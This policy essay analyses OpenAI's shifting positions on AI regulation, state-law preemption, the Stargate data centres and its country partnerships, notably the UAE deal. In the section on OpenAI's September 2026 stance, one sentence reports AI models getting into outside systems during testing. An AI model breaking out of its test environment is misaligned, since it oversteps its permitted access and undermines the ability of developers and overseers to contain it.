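OpenAI objects that a "growing patchwork" of state and international rules could make American companies less competitive. It made its fullest case in July 2026, when Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states lack the classified information and specialists to judge national security risks. He wrote that differing laws are hard for regulators to enforce and use up money that developers, especially start-ups, could spend on safety. He added that the United States needs a national standard before it can lead on an international one.

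The argument about expertise is strong, because no state can properly test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons. It supports federal testing, but it doesn't show that states should be barred from requiring a published safety plan or protecting whistleblowers. The point about start-ups is weaker here than for AI laws in general, because frontier safety laws apply mainly to a few very large developers. Lehane (2026) wrote in September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that federal rules should likewise cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories".

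### The fight over preemption

OpenAI repeated the offer on 13 March 2025, in its submission to the White House for the AI Action Plan. It counted 781 AI-related state bills that year and proposed to give companies relief from them in exchange for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. The submission also mentioned liability protections, which the Blueprint had not mentioned. OpenAI took a sharper tone on copyright, warning that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones lost fair use, the AI race was effectively over.

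In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to give the industry more than OpenAI had requested. Its budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without requiring any testing in return. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. By November Republicans were looking for another way to block state enforcement (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

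In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, took effect in January 2026. While California was still drafting the law, OpenAI had asked Newsom for a state version of the exchange proposed in the Blueprint, under which companies with a safety agreement with a federal agency would be treated as compliant.

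In June 2026, another executive order introduced the testing half of the exchange. It called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice.

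Mowshowitz had argued in early June, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, that this was likely because the government will act on an alarming enough test result whether or not a law authorises it. A scheme with no written power to stop a release may therefore end up with an unwritten one, which is harder for companies to predict and for courts to review. Lehane complained in July that an "undefined federal process" was no better than a patchwork of state laws.

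### OpenAI's papers of April and June 2026

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published on 6 April 2026, offers ideas for a world with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at all kinds of tasks. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era*, these ideas include a public wealth fund, safety-net programmes that respond quickly to upheaval, and faster building of the electricity grid.

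Critics called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism", meaning that OpenAI talked grandly about the future while resisting binding rules in the present. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* gives the best evidence for this charge by comparing the paper with SB 1047, which included outside audits, incident reporting and a public computing cluster. OpenAI's paper proposed audits, incident reporting and wider access to AI, but the company had earlier lobbied Newsom to veto the bill, which he did.

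Tech Policy Press also considers a more charitable explanation, that OpenAI objected mainly to a state making such rules. That fits what the company argued in 2024, but it fits less well with OpenAI's endorsements of state laws on the same subject, which began in 2026.

Two months later, OpenAI answered part of the charge by announcing a detailed federal framework in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Congress would build on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Companies would have to evaluate severe risks, hire independent auditors every year, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, would test the most capable models before public release. The framework covers loss of control and emphasizes *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up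 the development of better AI. Once these measures were in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks.

OpenAI also rejected "blanket safe harbors" from liability, a clear move away from its March 2025 submission. Mowshowitz called the framework "a highly reasonable document", quite a change from his view of the Blueprint. He worried that Congress would weaken the rules, or that the government would not enforce them, while the preemption remained in force.

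The testing would be compulsory, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), commenting on the framework for the Institute for Security and Technology in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the rule is therefore weakest when the agency is busiest. If four models arrive in a month and CAISI has the staff to test two, the other two can be released untested. She suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead. Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

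Khan also worries that preemption could remove working state rules years before the federal ones could function. Congress can displace state laws in a day, but there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. This seems to me the most serious practical problem with the framework. OpenAI promises that preemption would come with a "comprehensive" federal law, but that solves the problem only if the law has to be working before state laws are displaced.

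### Is the September 2026 position a reversal?

On 9 September 2026 Lehane wrote that the country needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, reported that the call followed incidents in which AI models from OpenAI and other developers had got into outside systems during testing. The Blueprint had left out a similar kind of risk. Euronews (2026) presented the announcement as a reversal in its headline, *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules*.

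Lehane also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, companion chatbots for young people, and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and said it changed its position because of a recent jump in capabilities. A week later, the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI has backed a federal mandate for outside audits.

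The positions compare as follows:

| | 2023 testimony | January 2025 Blueprint | June 2026 framework | September 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing or audits | Required | Voluntary | Required | Required |
| Government power to stop a release | Yes, through licences | None | None | Not specified |
| Loss of control | Covered | Not named | Covered | Covered |
| State rules on the same risks | Not part of the proposal | Displaced for companies that join | Displaced once federal rules exist | Welcome until Congress acts |

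OpenAI has plainly reversed the Blueprint's position on whether rules should be compulsory. It has not returned to the licensing it supported in 2023. Lehane wants governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but does not propose giving an agency the power to enforce them. He doesn't mention preemption, though he recommends the June framework, which includes it.

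Another reason for doubt is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna helped fund it. The group wants a national framework that overrides state rules, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI now recommends that act to Congress as a model.

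OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, and that it does not direct this one. Even if all of that is true, lawmakers may still get a mixed message, since a politician who supports a law that OpenAI likes may face advertisements that the company's president helped pay for. Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the positions are consistent once you look at who gets to write the rules. I think this is partly right, because it explains the steady interest in preemption but not why OpenAI would endorse California bills that it had previously declined to support.

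### Preemption in December 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law displacing state rules on frontier safety, but the proposals under discussion differed greatly from the Blueprint. The draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would put a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Those terms are much stricter than the voluntary testing the Blueprint proposed in exchange for preemption.

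Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but think a federal standard could follow. Any bill setting one would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

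## Stargate, exports and OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI started to build without waiting for new laws. On 21 January 2025, eight days after publishing the Blueprint, it announced Stargate at the White House with the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. The fourth funder was MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi.

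The Stargate announcement repeats the Blueprint's promises to reindustrialise the United States and protect its security, and Stargate needs the permits and power plants that the Blueprint requests from government. But Stargate is a private venture that needed no vote in Congress, and the Blueprint did not bring it about. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks data centres by satellite, reports that builders began clearing land for the first site in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024. That was eight months before OpenAI published the Blueprint.

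### Private money and the case for a backstop

The Blueprint argues for federal backstops on the grounds that private money may fall short. A week later, four investors announced plans to invest nearly three times the $175 billion that OpenAI had said was waiting to be invested worldwide. If they could raise that much, it is hard to see why taxpayers should share the risk.

The two positions can be reconciled because the Blueprint's $175 billion covered only infrastructure funds, while Stargate could also draw on company profits, bank loans and bonds. Those other sources make the $500 billion pledge more believable, but they also mean the Blueprint greatly understated the private money available. The pledge was still only an intention to invest, and lenders might still have wanted someone to guarantee the debt.

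In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is building on the site of a former uranium plant in Ohio. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia is backstopping the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else takes it. If SB Energy then has to sell the site, Nvidia would cover a shortfall of up to $105 billion.

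Nvidia is providing the kind of credit enhancement the Blueprint wanted from Washington. It has a reason to do so, since the campus will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its chips. But the guarantee also concentrates risk, because if demand for AI collapses, Nvidia could lose a major customer and have to pay out in the same year. Unlike taxpayers under a federal guarantee, though, Nvidia's shareholders chose to take that risk.

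### What Stargate has built

Abilene is by far the most advanced site. Its first building was running by September 2025, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there. Oracle said on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of *IT power*, the electricity that reaches the computers. Epoch AI estimates that the other two were running by 1 November, bringing the site to 824 megawatts at a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

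The table below shows OpenAI's main American sites. Capacities for the first seven come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) and include power for cooling and lighting, so Abilene's figure is higher here. The last two capacities are announced figures for newer projects.

| Site | Planned capacity (GW) | Latest reported state |
|---|---:|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026; the rest probably running |
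| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Under construction; permit for gas plant in November 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Under construction; completion projected for late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Under construction; no computing power online in July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundations under way in early 2026; completion projected for late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundations under way in early 2026; completion projected for late 2028 |
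| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Some land cleared by early 2026; no completion date |
| Georgia | 3.2 | Announced by July 2026 |
| Former uranium plant, Ohio | 10 | Leased in August 2026; first 0.8 GW due in 2028 |

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, says the company committed in January 2025 to "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029 and had already passed that figure. The written announcement of January 2025 gives a target in dollars but none in gigawatts. Secured capacity also includes capacity that is under contract but not yet running. Epoch AI later estimated that only two buildings at Abilene were running when OpenAI made the claim, with about 0.2 gigawatts of IT power between them.

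The original Stargate venture has progressed more slowly than construction at the sites. The Information reported in February 2026 that disagreements among the partners had stalled the venture for more than a year, according to The Financial News' *U.S. AI Data Center Project 'Stargate' Still Not Up and Running* (2026). Construction continued because OpenAI made separate deals under the Stargate name. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI (2026) also announced in January that it and SoftBank would each invest $500 million in SB Energy, which would build the Milam County site.

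OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site to about 2 gigawatts, and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900-megawatt site instead. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, from a newsletter on energy projects, links the decision by Stargate's developers to build their own power plants with long waits for a grid connection. Those waits had grown from two years to as many as seven in Northern Virginia.

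That choice has moved Stargate away from the solar, wind and nuclear power in the Blueprint's energy programme. At least three of the first seven sites will burn gas on site. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way*, reports that the Shackelford County campus received a permit for 620 gas engines on 19 November. An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. Texas issued the new permit, so faster federal permits could not have fixed this delay.

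OpenAI's job forecasts for the Ohio campus differ from those in its 2024 economic model. The company expects 2,500 long-term maintenance jobs there, or 25 for every 100 megawatts, compared with 80 in the model. The new figure may leave out some kinds of staff, but a state that relied on the old ratio would have expected 8,000 jobs. OpenAI also expects 35,000 construction jobs, more than the 28,000 obtained by doubling the model's figure for a 5-gigawatt site.

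After the November elections, OpenAI discussed lowering its expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027*. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reports that OpenAI has also promised the communities around its sites that it will pay in full for its electricity and grid upgrades, publish noise forecasts before building, and stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials, apart from narrow protections for security and trade secrets. OpenAI wants lawmakers to require some of these commitments across the industry. The Blueprint called for dramatically more federal spending on transmission and did not mention AI companies paying for their own connections.

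### Models for allies and the Compact for AI

The international part of OpenAI's agenda is based on the idea that other countries will build their AI on either American or Chinese technology. The Blueprint therefore calls for export policies that let companies share frontier models securely with allies and partners, while limiting exports to adversaries that might misuse or copy them. Washington would also lead a coalition working on shared safety standards and encourage companies to sell widely abroad.

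The proposal does not define who counts as a partner, which matters most for countries that do business with both Washington and Beijing. It also calls for preserving a vibrant open-source community, which is hard to reconcile with the limits on adversaries because anyone can download a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, once a company publishes them. OpenAI published the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025 and cannot keep them out of China.

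OpenAI proposes a Compact for AI to accompany the exports. The United States and its partners would make it easier to move capital and supplies for AI infrastructure across their borders, and members would agree to common security standards. OpenAI hopes the compact would grow into a network that could compete with China's infrastructure alliances. It has no budget, secretariat or list of members.

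OpenAI first drafted the compact in November 2024 as the "North American Compact for AI", which covered the Western Hemisphere. That draft suggested that the group could expand to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and its neighbours, which would host AI data centres with "appropriate measures to safeguard technology". By January OpenAI had removed the regional label and the reference to the Gulf, added the security standards, and dropped talent from the list of things that would move more easily between members.

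### From country tiers to individual deals

The Biden administration announced a new export rule on the same morning as the Blueprint, as Gizmode's *OpenAI calls on US government to feed its data into AI systems* noted. The rule sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could import advanced American chips fairly freely, most other countries, including the UAE, faced limits, and China and a few others remained shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

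This resembled the Blueprint's division between allies and adversaries, but it was much less generous to the countries in between. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to update the rule and to consider the size of foreign markets when planning exports. In May, just before companies had to comply with the rule, the administration went further and announced that it would rescind it.

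Trump replaced the tiers with export promotion and individual deals. In July 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to help companies export whole packages of American chips, models and applications. OpenAI is now an anchor partner of the resulting American AI Exports Program. Pax Silica, a State Department initiative launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains with Japan, South Korea and other partners, is the closest equivalent to the compact. The UAE joined it the following month.

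OpenAI got a policy close to the one it wanted on exports to friendly countries. It has had less success in getting predictable policy, as the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.

### How OpenAI for Countries works

OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, saying that many governments had asked for Stargates of their own. It set a first goal of ten projects with countries or regions. The basic exchange works like this:

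1. OpenAI helps to build data centres inside the partner country, so that sensitive data can stay there.
2. It provides a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, for uses such as health care, education and public services.
3. It develops security controls for the models and the buildings that house them.
4. OpenAI and local investors put money into a national fund for start-ups.
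5. The partner country invests in the global Stargate project, which OpenAI says will support "continued US-led AI leadership".

OpenAI coordinates all this with the US government, whose consent matters because many countries need an American export licence to buy the most advanced chips. The launch announcement does not make clear who pays for the local data centres, but it is clearer about the last step, in which foreign governments help to finance American infrastructure.

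The UAE was the first partner. On 15 May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the U.S. and UAE governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents the campus as part of a new technology agreement between the two countries, with the Emirati company G42 leading the consortium. OpenAI announced its own part, Stargate UAE, the following week.

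OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and says the UAE will also invest in Stargate in the United States. OpenAI promises to make ChatGPT available across the UAE and to help government, energy, health care and other sectors use its tools. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), says the cluster will cost $30 billion and that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology.

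The same report describes the risk of Iranian attack, which OpenAI's announcement had not mentioned. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials are now likely to spread the rest of the 5-gigawatt project across the country, and are considering air defences and underground buildings. Work on the first phase is expected to continue with some extra protection. G42 says the project is progressing as planned.

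The timetable seems to have slipped a little. Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, quoted the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund as saying work was "going full steam ahead". In late October 2026, after that quarter had ended, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* said the first 200 megawatts were still expected that year.

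Other partnerships vary widely in size. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes a non-binding agreement that specifies no investment. Two European data-centre projects had run into trouble by spring 2026, according to Tokenfeed's *OpenAI hits 10 gigawatts of compute three years early*, a brief news digest and not a strong source.

| Partner | Main content | Latest reported state |
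|---|---|---|
| UAE | 1 GW cluster, ChatGPT nationwide, Emirati investment in US Stargate | First 200 MW expected in 2026; wider campus under redesign |
| United Kingdom | Data centres | Paused over energy costs, according to Tokenfeed |
| Norway | Data centre | Site dropped, according to Tokenfeed |
| Chile | Training for civil servants, help for start-ups | Non-binding agreement signed in November 2026 |

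Of the three infrastructure projects in this table, only the one in a Gulf monarchy is still going ahead; the other two are in democracies. Energy and money explain this better than politics does. The monarchy has cheap power and a large state fund, and it can approve a huge campus without facing voters.

### Is the UAE partnership democratic AI?

OpenAI calls the programme "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". The Blueprint's definition of democratic AI is a more precise test, because it includes preventing governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens.

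The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties and imprisons critics, including the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor, who has been in prison since 2017. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother and the national security adviser, controls G42, which is OpenAI's main local partner and leads the project. OpenAI's announcement mentions no limit on how the government may use the tools, no outside monitoring, and no right for OpenAI to withdraw if officials use them for repression.

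None of this proves that the UAE has used OpenAI's models to control anyone. But the Blueprint's condition requires preventing such use, and the announcement describes no way to do so. OpenAI's general usage policies prohibit some kinds of surveillance, but enforcing them would mean confronting a government that hosts OpenAI's servers and invests in its infrastructure. The financial tie may also grow. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

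OpenAI replies that countries will adopt AI whatever the company does. It presents the programme as a "clear alternative to authoritarian versions of AI", and argues that working closely with the US government is the best way to spread democratic AI. This argument has some merit. The UAE accepted limits on its dealings with China, and an Emirati student may get franker answers from ChatGPT than from the local press.

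But the reply mostly shows that the deal is good for American strategy. A government can stop buying Chinese technology and still use American technology to watch its citizens. OpenAI's documents confuse siding with the United States with being democratic. They offer the compact to "allies and partner nations", a category that depends on foreign policy, and then call the result democratic. Judging by its announcement, the UAE partnership fails the Blueprint's own test.

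### Sovereignty and the cost to poorer countries

OpenAI also promises *sovereign* AI, and argues that data centres inside a country help it control its data. Critics of such arrangements object that a country that depends on an American supplier is not sovereign. Both sides have a point, because OpenAI uses the word to mean control over data, while the critics use it to mean independence from foreign suppliers.

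Local servers give a government more say over where records are kept and who can enter the building, but they do not let it inspect or retrain the model, or keep an old version running after OpenAI retires it. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, also allows American authorities to demand data that American providers control, even if it is stored abroad. OpenAI for Germany, announced in September 2025, partly addresses this problem by offering the service through a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, although the subsidiary's cloud still runs on Microsoft technology.

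When Anthropic's models were withdrawn, a foreign health service that had built its appointment system on one of them could have lost access to that model for nearly three weeks because of an order from Washington. A domestic data centre would not have helped if the order covered the model.

OpenAI could fairly answer that almost no country can make its own advanced chips and frontier models, so nearly every government that wants the best models has to choose whom to depend on. For many public services, though, a government could run an open-weight model such as gpt-oss on its own machines, where no supplier could switch it off. It would have more control over a less capable model, so a sensible government might want to use both kinds.

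For poorer countries, the more basic difficulty is cost. At Abilene's estimated cost per megawatt, a data centre with 100 megawatts of IT power would cost about $3.8 billion, more than a quarter of Rwanda's annual economic output. Partner countries are also supposed to invest in Stargate, so a poor country would be helping to finance infrastructure in a rich one.

Chile's agreement, which covers training and software but no data centre, suggests a cheaper route. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI capability drops about tenfold every year. At that rate, a service that costs $1 million today would cost $10,000 in two years. This would help governments that buy access, but it is also a reason not to borrow billions for chips that newer ones will soon outperform.

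A country could instead rent computing capacity from a data center in a nearby country. OpenAI says Stargate UAE could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. A government in East Africa could use it to avoid the cost of building its own data center, but its citizens' data might then be stored in Abu Dhabi, on servers run by foreign companies and subject to another country's laws.
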